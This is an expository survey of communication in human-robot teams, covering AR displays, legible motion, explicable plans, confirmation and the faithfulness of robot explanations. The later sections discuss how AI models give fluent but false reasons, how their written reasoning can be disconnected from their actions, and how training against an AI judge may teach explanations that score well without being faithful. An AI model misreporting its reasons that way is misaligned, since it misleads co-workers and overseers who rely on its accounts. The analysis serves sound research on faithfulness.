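An augmented-reality headset draws images over the wearer's view of the room, so the wearer can see them without turning to a separate screen. *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022) studies guidance given through such a headset during a joint search. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) reports the results in detail.

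Nineteen people each worked with a virtual drone to find four mines hidden in a 9 × 5 grid of boxes. The drone moved three squares for every one the person moved, but only the person could defuse a mine. The drone's sensor gave a false alarm at 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of mines. In one round, the headset showed arrows to the next box worth opening. In another, it showed a heatmap, which coloured each square according to how likely it was to hide a mine. The last round combined the two.

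| Display | Time to finish | Time per move | Moves that followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 s | 8.6 s | 83% |
| Heatmap | 297 s | 10.4 s | no advice given |
| Both | 237 s | 8.7 s | 78% |

The arrows showed people what to do, and the heatmap showed why. People took almost 2 seconds longer per move with the heatmap alone than with the arrows alone (p = 0.045). They finished significantly faster with both displays than with the heatmap alone (p = 0.024), perhaps because they consulted the heatmap only when they doubted an arrow. The combined display always came last, so practice may explain some of its advantage. The difference between the combined display and the arrows alone was not significant.

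People trusted the arrows least and ranked them well below both the heatmap and the combination. Of the 19 people, 11 would have chosen the combination for another round. They were bothered most when a new drone reading made an arrow suddenly point back the way they had come, and without the heatmap they couldn't tell why.

Some people missed changes to the heatmap that were outside their field of view. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes) proposes adding a spoken alert that directs the person to a marked square, where the display alternates between the old estimate and the new one. The alert would play only when the change affects the recommended route. The paper also suggests penalising the planner slightly for changing the route, so that it reverses the arrow only when the gain outweighs the confusion.

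Boateng, Zhang and Zhang (2023) point out in *Implicit Projection* that explicit projections interrupt the smooth teamwork they are meant to support, and propose virtual shadows as a subtler kind of display.

### Movement that reveals the goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. A hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups is predictable, but for much of the reach an observer can't tell which cup it is heading for.

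Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that observers expect the robot to move efficiently, and that a goal seems less likely the more of a detour the robot's path would be on the way to it. Suppose the robot starts at *S* and has reached *Q*. Let C(*S*→*Q*) be the cost of the path so far, and V(*X*, *G*) the lowest possible cost of getting from a point *X* to a goal *G*. Then

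P(*G* | *S*→*Q*) = P(*G*) × exp[V(*S*, *G*) − C(*S*→*Q*) − V(*Q*, *G*)] / *Z*.

P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The bracketed term is zero if the robot is on the most efficient route to *G*, and becomes more negative as the detour grows.

The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal *R* during the movement, with more weight on the early part. If the movement lasts from time 0 to *T*,

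legibility = ∫ P(*R* | path up to *t*) × (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely. As a simple version of the cost that Dragan and Srinivasa use, let V be half the squared distance to the cup, with distance measured in units of 10 cm. The choice of unit determines how much an observer infers from a small detour.

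Halfway along the direct path, the hand is 20 cm forward and 5 cm to the right. V is ½ × (0.5² + 2²) = 2.125 for the right cup and ½ × (1.5² + 2²) = 3.125 for the left. The rest of the formula is the same for both cups, so the difference of 1 in V gives odds of e¹ to 1 in favour of the right cup, a probability of 73%. If the hand is instead 12.5 cm to the right, the difference in V is 2.5 and the probability is 92%.

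| Part of the reach completed | Direct path: distance to the right | Probability of right cup | Bent path: distance to the right | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 50% | 0 cm | 50% |
| One quarter | 2.5 cm | 62% | 7.5 cm | 82% |
| Half | 5 cm | 73% | 12.5 cm | 92% |
| Three quarters | 7.5 cm | 82% | 12.5 cm | 92% |

Moving forward brings the hand closer to both cups by the same amount, so only sideways movement shows the observer which cup the robot is reaching for. The score gives more weight to early information, so the legible path swings out to the right first and curves back to the cup at the end. With weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the four moments in the table, the direct path scores 0.61 and the bent path 0.72.

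The bent path is only about 3 cm longer. If both reaches take 2 seconds, a person who waits until they are 80% sure which cup the robot is reaching for could reach for the left cup after about 0.5 seconds with the bent path, instead of 1.4 with the straight one. With three cups in a row, though, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest an outer cup.

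In this example, the formula doesn't limit exaggeration, because every extra centimetre to the right makes the right cup look more likely. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot had broken down or wanted something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum cost for the path. To choose it, they showed 297 people slow videos of a moving dot and asked them to stop the video once they knew the dot's goal. Scores, which combined speed and accuracy, improved as the maximum rose to 40, but not beyond that. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the path with a maximum of 320 were less confident than those who saw the path with a maximum of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

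An earlier experiment with 432 people compared legible and predictable paths for a dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Wrong guesses scored 0, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73 (p = 0.019), but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The calculation failed to identify the path that people expected from the two-armed robot. When asked how it would move, five more people gave five different answers. One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. Designers should therefore find out how people expect a particular robot to move before calculating a path that departs from those expectations.

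All these participants watched videos, whereas Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people who shared a physical task with a robot. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion, and motion planned without considering the observer could make the team less efficient.

Legible motion is most useful when a person and a robot reach for things on the same bench, and less helpful for the cabinet robot's first trip. A clear turn towards the screw store would show the co-worker sooner that the screws are coming first, but not that a queue is about to form. A co-worker who still believes that the panels should come first would just give the mistaken order sooner. The robot should mention the queue before it moves.

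Legible movement also poses a safety problem. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path showed which of two goals the robot was heading for by passing closer to an obstacle than people would expect. A robot that works around people would need a separate limit on how close it may come to them.

### Doing what the person expects

The robot can also avoid the need to explain by doing what its co-worker expects, even if another plan is better. Researchers call this explicable behaviour. Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, define an explicable plan as the plan π that minimises

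cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′),

where π′ is the plan the person expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and α sets how much the difference matters.

For the cabinet robot, let dist be the number of trips that are out of their expected place. Fetching the screws first causes 8 idle minutes and puts both trips out of place, for a total of 8 + 2α. Fetching the panels first causes 12 idle minutes but matches the co-worker's expectation, for a total of 12. If α is greater than 2, the robot fetches the panels first, adding 4 idle minutes to avoid looking wrong to the co-worker.

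The robot usually can't observe π′. Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues instead asked people, after each action of a simulated rescue robot, whether that action made sense. They trained a program on 34 of these runs to predict the answers. Their method also plans the person's actions along with the robot's, and replans if the person departs from the plan. On four test problems, the share of actions in its plans that counted as explicable was within 0.1% of the share in plans that people produced with the robot, while the share in an ordinary planner's plans differed by 13.9%. But the researchers counted every human action as explicable, and they didn't measure whether people worked better with such plans.

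A robot can combine explicable behaviour with explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues score each option by adding weighted penalties for the effort the plan takes, the communication needed to explain it and whatever still looks wrong afterwards. In their example, a robot in a damaged building can take its best route only if it tells its commander about two corridors. It can also stay silent and clear some rubble, which takes more effort but looks sensible on the commander's old map. As a compromise, it can report one blocked corridor and clear the rubble. If the penalty for communicating each fact is 50 units, silently clearing the rubble is the best choice. A low penalty favours the better route with an explanation.

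At the cabinet bench, explaining is much better than doing what the co-worker expects. Mentioning the queue takes about 10 seconds, while doing what they expect adds 4 idle minutes. The robot should try to explain even if the workshop is so noisy that the message often fails. Suppose the co-worker will certainly order the panels first unless they hear about the queue, and gives the order before the robot leaves. By the cost rule for speaking, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of success, because failure only leaves the robot with the plan it would otherwise have chosen.

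Noise matters more when the unexpected plan saves less time. If the plan saves only 20 seconds, a 10-second explanation has to succeed more than half the time to be worthwhile. If passing the bench on the unexpected side saves only 3 seconds, the robot should pass on the usual side.

If the robot often deviates slightly from what people expect, whether it should explain itself depends on who is watching. A regular co-worker who hears once why the robot passes on the other side may not need to hear it again, so by the fourth trip the robot would have saved more than the 10 seconds it spent explaining. In a corridor full of visitors, the robot would have to explain itself to new people every time, so explicable behaviour is the better choice. It is also better if the reason for deviating changes from trip to trip, because each small saving would then need its own explanation.

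A robot can sometimes explain something through an ordinary action. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that when a robot opens a door, anyone watching learns that the door was unlocked. A planner can therefore leave out of its explanation any facts that the person is about to see.

### Asking before acting

A robot that has just received a request faces a similar choice between confirming what it has understood and starting work, letting its actions show it. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) tested how this choice affects the effort people put into communicating.

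Thirty-two people each worked with a mobile robot to stock shelves in a pretend grocery store and to prepare an injection for an imaginary patient who was critically ill. For half of them, the robot always confirmed before acting, for example by asking whether a test tube should go in the middle of the table, while for the other half it acted without asking. Within each half, the robot understood requests correctly for eight people and misunderstood them in plausible ways for the other eight. A second robot also made scripted indirect requests, so that everyone saw how their partner handled them.

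People's sense of mutual understanding depended on whether the robot interpreted requests correctly, and confirming had no significant effect on it. Misunderstandings also made people feel they were putting in more effort (p = 0.016). The estimates suggest that confirming added effort when the robot had understood and reduced it when the robot had not, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061).

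Zhang and colleagues also report that confirming increased people's effort overall, though slightly less in the medical task (p < 0.001 for both), but these results are doubtful. Four of the seven estimates in that analysis, including these two, have a standard error of exactly 0.002, while the other three have standard errors from 0.8 to 1.9. Groups of eight people can't give such precise results, so the software probably failed to calculate the uncertainty.

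The interviews are better evidence that the stakes matter. In the grocery task, people found it tiring to confirm things that seemed obvious, and one wanted to "press a skip button". Another gave unusually precise instructions to avoid being asked. In the medical task, people welcomed the same questions, even when the robot had already understood them. One person whose robot never confirmed anything tested its understanding by asking where the right powder was before requesting it. Still, six participants said the stakes made no difference to them because they knew it was a simulation.

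Zhang and colleagues recommend that a robot check with the person when a mistake would be serious, and otherwise act without asking if it is confident. Occasional minor mistakes are acceptable as long as the person can stop the robot. The cabinet robot can decide when to ask using the same rule it uses for explanations. If a question and its answer take 5 seconds and fetching the wrong load wastes a 4-minute trip, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 2%. If it might only hand over the wrong screwdriver, which takes 10 seconds to swap, it should ask only when that chance is above 50%.

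### Signs of the wrong channel

If people miss messages, the channel may not reach them where they work. When a co-worker at the cabinet bench asks when the panels will arrive, even though the display shows the time, they probably can't see the screen comfortably from where they stand. A short spoken cue, like the one Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes propose for changes outside the field of view, could help someone whose back is turned, while a brighter display may not.

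When people stop working during a robot's message, it is a sign that the message takes too much attention. They may put down a tool to listen, turn away from the bench to read, or wait for the robot to finish a sentence, as they did with the medical cart. A designer can time these pauses on video and compare them with pauses when the robot is silent.

Wrong guesses about the robot's goal are harder to spot, because people may not mention them. One test is to stop the robot halfway through a movement and ask people where it is going, with "somewhere else" as a possible answer. Lights and sounds need testing too. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which people thought a robot's status lights showed that it had detected their gestures, when the lights only showed whether it was moving. Asking a few newcomers what each signal means, without explaining it first, would reveal such a mistake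 before people rely on the signal.

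## Checking that the stated reasons match what the robot does

Arnold and colleagues want a robot's explanations to describe the real process behind its actions. This is harder to ensure when a neural network writes the explanation, because it can produce a fluent sentence about almost anything, true or not. In one current design, a language model answers questions from a record of what the robot has done. In another, the network that moves the robot writes out its reasoning before acting. Either design can give a co-worker a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the action, so designers need to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it states the reasons that produced the action.

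### Answers from the robot's log

Many robots keep a time-stamped log of what they sensed and did. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes systems, including one by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, in which a language model uses the log to explain the robot's behaviour. Before language models were common, robots filled in sentence templates written by programmers. *HEXAR* (2026), a proposed architecture for explainable robots, cites work by LeMasurier and colleagues that compares such templates with generated explanations of robot failures.

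Suppose the cabinet robot is fetching the screws before the panels because of the queue, but its planner never wrote the forecast or its comparison of the two orders to the log. The log has only four entries for minute 0: the bench is empty, the battery is at 60%, a trolley is standing in the aisle to the panel store, and the robot is leaving for the screws. When the co-worker asks why it isn't fetching the panels first, a language model working from this log could answer, "There's a trolley in the way of the panels, so I'm getting the screws first." This sounds sensible but is false. The co-worker may now move the trolley and send the robot for the panels, which would add 4 idle minutes.

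A template can't produce a made-up reason about a trolley if the software copies the reason from a field that the planner fills in. But if a programmer has written "because of a queue" into the template itself, the robot will give that reason even when the real reason it fetches the screws first is that the panels have run out.

If the robot has a planner, engineers can test a stated reason by removing the fact it cites from the planning problem and planning again. The robot still fetches the screws first when it plans without the trolley, but it fetches the panels first when it plans without the queue, so the queue explains the choice and the trolley doesn't.

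This test can miss a true reason when the robot has two and either would be enough to produce the same action. If a supervisor had also ordered the robot to fetch the screws first, it would still do so if the engineers removed only the queue or only the order, so they would have to remove both.

In the safest design, the planner stores its comparison when it decides, and the language model only puts that comparison into words. Software can then check the names and numbers in the answer against the stored comparison.

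### Reasoning written before a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It has no separate planner, but some of these models write a short text before they move. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot arm lists the steps of its task, the steps it has completed and the next step, such as picking up a can of soup.

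*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving model that writes more about its reasons. The model describes the scene, justifies its next action, and picks a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or keeping to its lane. It then produces a path for the next 6 seconds.

It is tempting to read such text as a record of how the model decided, but the structure of the model doesn't guarantee this. Let *o* be what the robot observes, *z* the text it writes and *a* the movement. The model works in two stages:

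P(*a*, *z* | *o*) = P(*z* | *o*) × P(*a* | *z*, *o*).

In the second stage, the network receives both the text and the camera images, so it can choose a movement directly from the images without using the text it has just written.

The training examples can also teach a model to write plausible reasons instead of true ones. Foutter and colleagues produced their examples by showing Gemini, Google's AI model, a camera image and the path and speed a human driver had chosen, then instructing it to justify the choice without mentioning the path. Gemini's justifications are therefore guesses, made after the fact, about why the driver acted that way. A network trained on them learns to write similar guesses about its own driving.

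### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing a sentence about a cyclist might improve a car's path only because writing a sentence on any subject gives the network more computation.

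To see whether explanations and driving improve together, researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA. One had learned from annotated examples, and the other had further training with reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then measured which version's path was closer to the recorded one, comparing sideways and forward errors separately.

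Sideways errors decreased most reliably when further training also produced a better explanation. But they also decreased in other cases, including some where the original explanation was better and some where neither explanation fitted the scene. When the original and new explanations were of similar quality, forward errors decreased by similar amounts whether or not the explanations fitted the scene. So better performance doesn't show that a robot's stated reasons have become more accurate.

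The comparison doesn't show that the text has no effect on the driving. It relies on one annotator, and dividing 200 scenes into six categories leaves some categories small. It also measures whether an explanation fits the scene, not whether it is faithful to the car's reason for acting. If a car brakes because its network has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian, "There's a pedestrian ahead" is a faithful explanation even though no pedestrian is there.

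### Changing the reason to see whether the movement follows

A more direct test is to change what the robot has written and see whether its movement changes too. In Foutter and colleagues' example, a car has decided to keep to its lane, and a researcher replaces that decision with "turn right". If the text controls the car, the new path must turn right, even though the camera images would have led the car to go straight.

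For a single stated decision, their definition of faithfulness amounts to

P(*a* | do(*z* = *z*′), *o*) = P(*a* | *z*′),

where do(*z* = *z*′) means that the researcher replaces the model's own text *z* with *z*′. The right-hand side leaves out the observation *o*, so the images may influence the movement only through the text.

No useful robot could meet this standard if it were taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is, and "pick up the screws" doesn't give their position to the millimetre. A more practical standard would let the images affect how the robot carries out a decision, but not which decision it carries out.

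At the cabinet bench, for example, a robot arm might write, "The co-worker's hand is on the panel, so I should wait," and then wait. In a simulation, engineers could replace that sentence with "The panel is clear, so I should put the screws down," and let the network continue. If the arm still waits, the hand may not have been the reason. Replacing only the final decision, "wait", would be a weaker test, because it would show whether the arm acts on its stated decision but not whether that decision depended on the hand.

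The engineers should also reword the original reason without changing its meaning, and the movement should stay the same. They should prefer images that are compatible with both reasons, such as one of a hand near the edge of the panel. A reason that plainly contradicts the images may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network behaves in normal work. If the movement follows the altered reason in all of 59 randomly chosen situations, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would in at least 95% of similar situations.

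Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of test generally impractical to use directly as a training target. They use checks that need only the finished text and path.

### Five checks, and a robot that passes them all

The checks compare five pairs: the camera image with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, the decision with the path, and the justification with the path. The last comparison catches a car that gives a reason for slowing down, makes a compatible decision, and then speeds up. An explanation is consistent only if it passes all five checks.

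The researchers had Gemini apply the checks to 40,000 examples, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of the cases compared, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to make the same judgements, and used its scores as part of the reward for training a driving model.

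The table compares this model with two others on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All three started from the same version, trained on examples from the United States. Further training then rewarded one for accurate paths and another for reasoning that agreed with the reference explanations.

| Pair that has to agree | Rewarded for accurate paths | Rewarded for matching reference reasoning | Rewarded by Pinocchio |
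|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Path error (lower is better) | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Foutter and colleagues report these results (61.4% compared with 57.5% and 43.4%) as gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The tradeoff was a path error about 4% higher than that of the model rewarded for accurate paths. The Pinocchio model did best on the two checks that involve the path, which matter most to someone who has to predict a robot's movements. However, almost 4 in 10 of its explanations failed at least one check.

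The scoring method may also explain part of the gains. Gemini supplied the judgements that Pinocchio learned to imitate and also scored the final models, so training against Pinocchio could have taught the driving model to produce explanations that Gemini tends to score highly. Human scores for the final explanations would be better evidence.

Even with a perfect judge, passing every check wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a warning lamp at the cabinet bench lights whenever a hand enters the work area. During training, the network learns to stop the arm when the lamp is on. It also learns to describe hands in its text, because the training examples do.

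One morning, the co-worker's hand is on the panel. The robot correctly describes the hand, writes that it should wait to avoid hurting the person, chooses "wait" and waits. All five pairs agree, even though the arm stopped because of the lamp. If the bulb fails the next day, the robot may write the same text and move anyway. The checks would then find that the movement contradicted the decision, but perhaps not before the arm reached the hand. Engineers could have exposed the problem in advance by replacing the sentence about the hand, because the arm would have kept waiting because of the lamp.

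Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, arguing that the checks are necessary but not sufficient. They offer a proof that any faithful model would pass them, but it assumes that each step agrees in meaning with the one that produced it, which isn't true when a robot misperceives something. A car that brakes for an imaginary pedestrian, and reports that pedestrian, fails the first check although its explanation is faithful. The checks are still useful for finding errors, but a failed check can mean either that the robot misreported its reason or that it accurately reported a mistaken one.

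One comparison model was rewarded for how its driving responded when its reasoning was altered. It passed all five checks 43.9% of the time, barely more than the model rewarded for accurate paths. The checks don't measure whether the reasoning text controls the path, so this training may still have made the model more faithful.

The researchers also used AI to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. In 7.6% of these scenes, the model trained with Pinocchio responded to the hazard in both its reasoning and its path, and the two were properly connected. Alpamayo did so in 4.6%. The reported 1.6-fold improvement comes from this comparison of about 5 scenes against 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

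The Pinocchio model's path responded appropriately to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its reasoning did so in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least 9 scenes, the path suited the hazard although the text did not respond to it. Unless the car would have taken a suitable path anyway, the images must have affected its movement without going through the stated reasons. Adding a hazard therefore can't replace the test of changing the text, because a new image can change both the text and the movement even if neither affects the other.

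### Comparing the written plan with the outcome

A co-worker may care more about whether a robot will do what it has just announced than about how it chose its movement. Wu, Li and colleagues check this while the robot is running. In their simulated kitchen, a robot could correctly write that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead. On familiar tasks, a model trained on their smallest dataset always wrote the correct plan but failed 8% of the time, mostly because its movements didn't carry out the plan.

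Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
4. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that can interpret images, compares the predicted result with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The table shows how often the robot completed its task after training on the largest dataset.

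| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New descriptions of the objects | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |

The check can only choose from the movements that the model proposes. After training on the smallest dataset, the robot completed 18% of the new combinations without the check and 16% with it, presumably because few of the proposed movements would have worked. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when something blocked the view or when it had to judge whether the gripper was touching an object.

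Wu, Li and colleagues call this a method for improving faithfulness, by which they mean that the outcome matches the plan. The match alone doesn't show that the robot moved because of what it had written. But the check does make the movement depend partly on the text. If the robot wrote "butter" instead of "soup", GPT-4o should reject the sequences that pick up soup. The co-worker can then rely more on what the robot says it will do next, but the check doesn't test why the robot chose that step.

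The added delay matters at a workbench. With ten candidates, computation took an average of 347 milliseconds per step of movement, compared with 86 milliseconds to generate one candidate without checking it. Over 100 steps, the difference is 26 seconds. Some waits were much longer than the average, since each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. The robot can generate other candidates in the meantime, but it can't safely begin a movement until that movement has passed the check.

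The robot also performed the task in this simulator, so the simulator's predictions were unusually good. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either might fail to predict that a co-worker is about to move the soup.

Written reasoning may also become less common. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for controlling a robot, because one written step can cover many movements while barely affecting the one the robot needs now. Their model reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into words. On simulated tasks with altered objects, positions and instructions, its average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for a strong existing model. Co-workers can't read these numbers, although a second copy of the network can use them, so explaining such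 a robot would require finding recognisable concepts inside the network.

### Reading concepts out of a self-driving car

A team from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional has done this with a driving network. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, rebuilt the end of the network so that every decision has to pass through a set of named concepts. Their system, CW-Net, works in five steps:

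1. The planner proposes a set of possible paths.
2. The network turns each path, together with the surrounding scene, into a list of numbers.
3. CW-Net converts these numbers into scores for concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist".
4. A final layer rates each path using only its concept scores, and the planner selects the path with the highest rating.
5. A dashboard shows the concept scores for the selected path as percentages.

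In the original planner, the final layer rated the numbers from step 2 directly. The researchers left the earlier parts of the network unchanged. They trained the new parts to recognise labelled concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the two versions' driving scores differed by less than 1%.

The car computes the concepts as a step in reaching its decision, so it doesn't have to generate an explanation afterwards. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the explanations appear in real time, together with the path. People may take longer to understand them. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that, according to the project's website, drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

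The concept labels often don't match what is on the road. Their average accuracy was 54% and their average precision 23%, so many detections were false alarms. But a false alarm still affects how the planner rates a path, so it can be the true reason for a bad decision. The label "Approaching stopped vehicle" therefore shows a driver how the planner has classified the situation, not whether a vehicle is actually there.

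On a private test track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. There was no vehicle ahead, so the explanation correctly pointed to a false detection. But it couldn't show what caused the false detection, which an engineer would need to know to fix it.

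In another incident, the car repeatedly stopped just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "Close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. This evidence is weaker because, as Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the test used a variant in which the concept detector ran alongside the original planner without influencing it. They acknowledge that such explanations may be less faithful, so moving the car was an important test of the explanation.

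The third incident involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner couldn't take in information about cyclists and had chosen paths on which the car would have hit the cyclist. A separate safety system had stopped the car. The display accurately showed that the planner wasn't accounting for the cyclist, but it didn't show why the car had stopped. An explanation can therefore accurately describe one part of a robot but leave out the part that produced the action.

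Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the final layer receives only the concept scores. This is a stronger guarantee than the five consistency checks provide, but it applies to the scores and not necessarily to their labels. A score is a precise number, and small variations in it could carry information its label doesn't mention. The car drove almost as well as before even though the labels were often wrong, which suggests the scores may carry such information. Engineers could test this by changing one score and checking whether the car responds as the label would lead a driver to expect.

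The researchers then showed recordings of the incidents to 9 drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 other people. Participants chose the most likely reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, both before and after seeing the explanations. Afterwards, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts understood the reasons better. Those whose understanding improved more also tended to improve more at predicting what the car would do. But everyone saw the explanations before answering again, so part of the improvement could come from answering a second time or from taking the display as a hint.

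Another online study, of 100 people, used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. In surprising situations, the explanations improved participants' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would come next. They didn't reduce it in ordinary situations. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Those gaps made it useful for studying surprises, but a display like this may help less often in a car that makes fewer mistakes.

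### From the road to the workbench

Kenny and colleagues expect their method to work for other machines, including robots controlled by vision-language-action models. The basic design could transfer, but the evidence from driving may not apply. The safety driver's job was to watch the car, and the driver could compare the explanation with the road ahead. A cabinet-builder at the bench has other work to do, may see the display only now and then, and can't see the queue at the screw store to check an explanation against it.

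The concepts would also have to be different. Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net on large driving datasets with labels for common situations, and few workshops have similar data for hands, tools and half-built furniture. The driving concepts mostly describe what is happening now, while the cabinet robot's reason involves the next 18 minutes. A co-worker who saw "Queue expected: 90%" on a display would learn that the forecast mattered but not how the two orders compare, which is also a limitation of feature attribution.

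Shared work also makes the tests harder to run. Foutter and colleagues compared predicted paths with recordings, so no other driver could react to what the model did. Wu, Li and colleagues studied manual tasks, but their simulated kitchen had no people in it. At a real bench, the robot's announcement can change what the co-worker does. If the robot says it will pick up the screws, the person may hand them over, and the robot's movement will no longer match the plan it announced. An automatic check might count the announcement as false, even though the robot stated its plan correctly.

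The cyclist incident probably has the clearest parallel in a workshop. A robot arm may have a safety system that stops it on contact, separate from the planner or network that chooses its movements. If the arm touches the co-worker's sleeve and stops, an explanation based only on the planner or network might attribute the stop to a decision to let the person finish. The co-worker could then trust the arm to keep its distance next time. The robot should record which system stopped the arm, and the explanation should begin with that: "My contact sensor stopped me. I hadn't planned to wait."

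## Explaining failures and changes of plan

A robot can explain its decisions from its plan, its values or its rules, but it can't explain a dropped box that way. Suppose the cabinet robot's gripper loses its hold on the box of screws halfway back to the bench. In the robot's model, the robot is holding the box once it has picked it up, and the plan continues to a delivery at minute 4. The plan's causal links all lead to that delivery. Replanning uses the same model, so it has the same gap. Model reconciliation doesn't help either, because the screws are on their way in both the robot's model and the co-worker's.

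*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) distinguishes explanations that justify a plan from those that give the cause of an unexpected failure so that a person can help the robot recover.

To explain a failure, the robot can start by comparing the predicted effect of each action with its sensor readings. If the model predicts that the gripper is holding a box but the force sensor reads zero, the grip has failed. This comparison shows only which step went wrong. To find out why, the robot needs knowledge that its planner doesn't use, such as a list of known faults and their symptoms.

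### Four situations at the bench

After any surprise, the co-worker needs to know what happened, whether it will happen again and what to do now. The answers depend on the kind of surprise.

| Situation | What happened | Will it happen again? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical slip | The box of screws fell out of the gripper. | Probably, if the gripper pads are worn | Watch out for screws in the aisle and expect a delay |
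| False belief | The robot delivered 50 mm screws and recorded them as 40 mm, because someone had filled the bin wrongly. | Yes, on every trip to that bin until someone corrects it | Don't use these screws |
| Outside event | A pallet is blocking the aisle to the panel store. | Only if people keep leaving pallets there | Move the pallet or wait for the robot to go round |
| Deliberate change of plan | The queue was called off, so the robot turned back to fetch the panels first. | Yes, whenever a new forecast changes the best order | Expect the panels at minute 6 |

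The robot's false belief is the hardest failure to explain, because the robot has no sign that anything is wrong. It has logged a successful delivery, and the co-worker will probably discover the mistake first.

The change of plan is the easiest to explain, because the new forecast is in the robot's model and the earlier methods work again. If the robot learns at minute 1 that no queue will form, it can be back at the bench at minute 2 and deliver the panels at minute 6. The screws follow at minute 10, before the co-worker needs them, so the idle time falls from 8 minutes to 6. But a robot that comes back empty-handed looks broken to the co-worker at the bench. The robot also has to keep its old plan and forecast, or it can't explain what has changed. If it has already told the co-worker about the queue, it must correct what it said.

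### Helping an untrained person fix a fault

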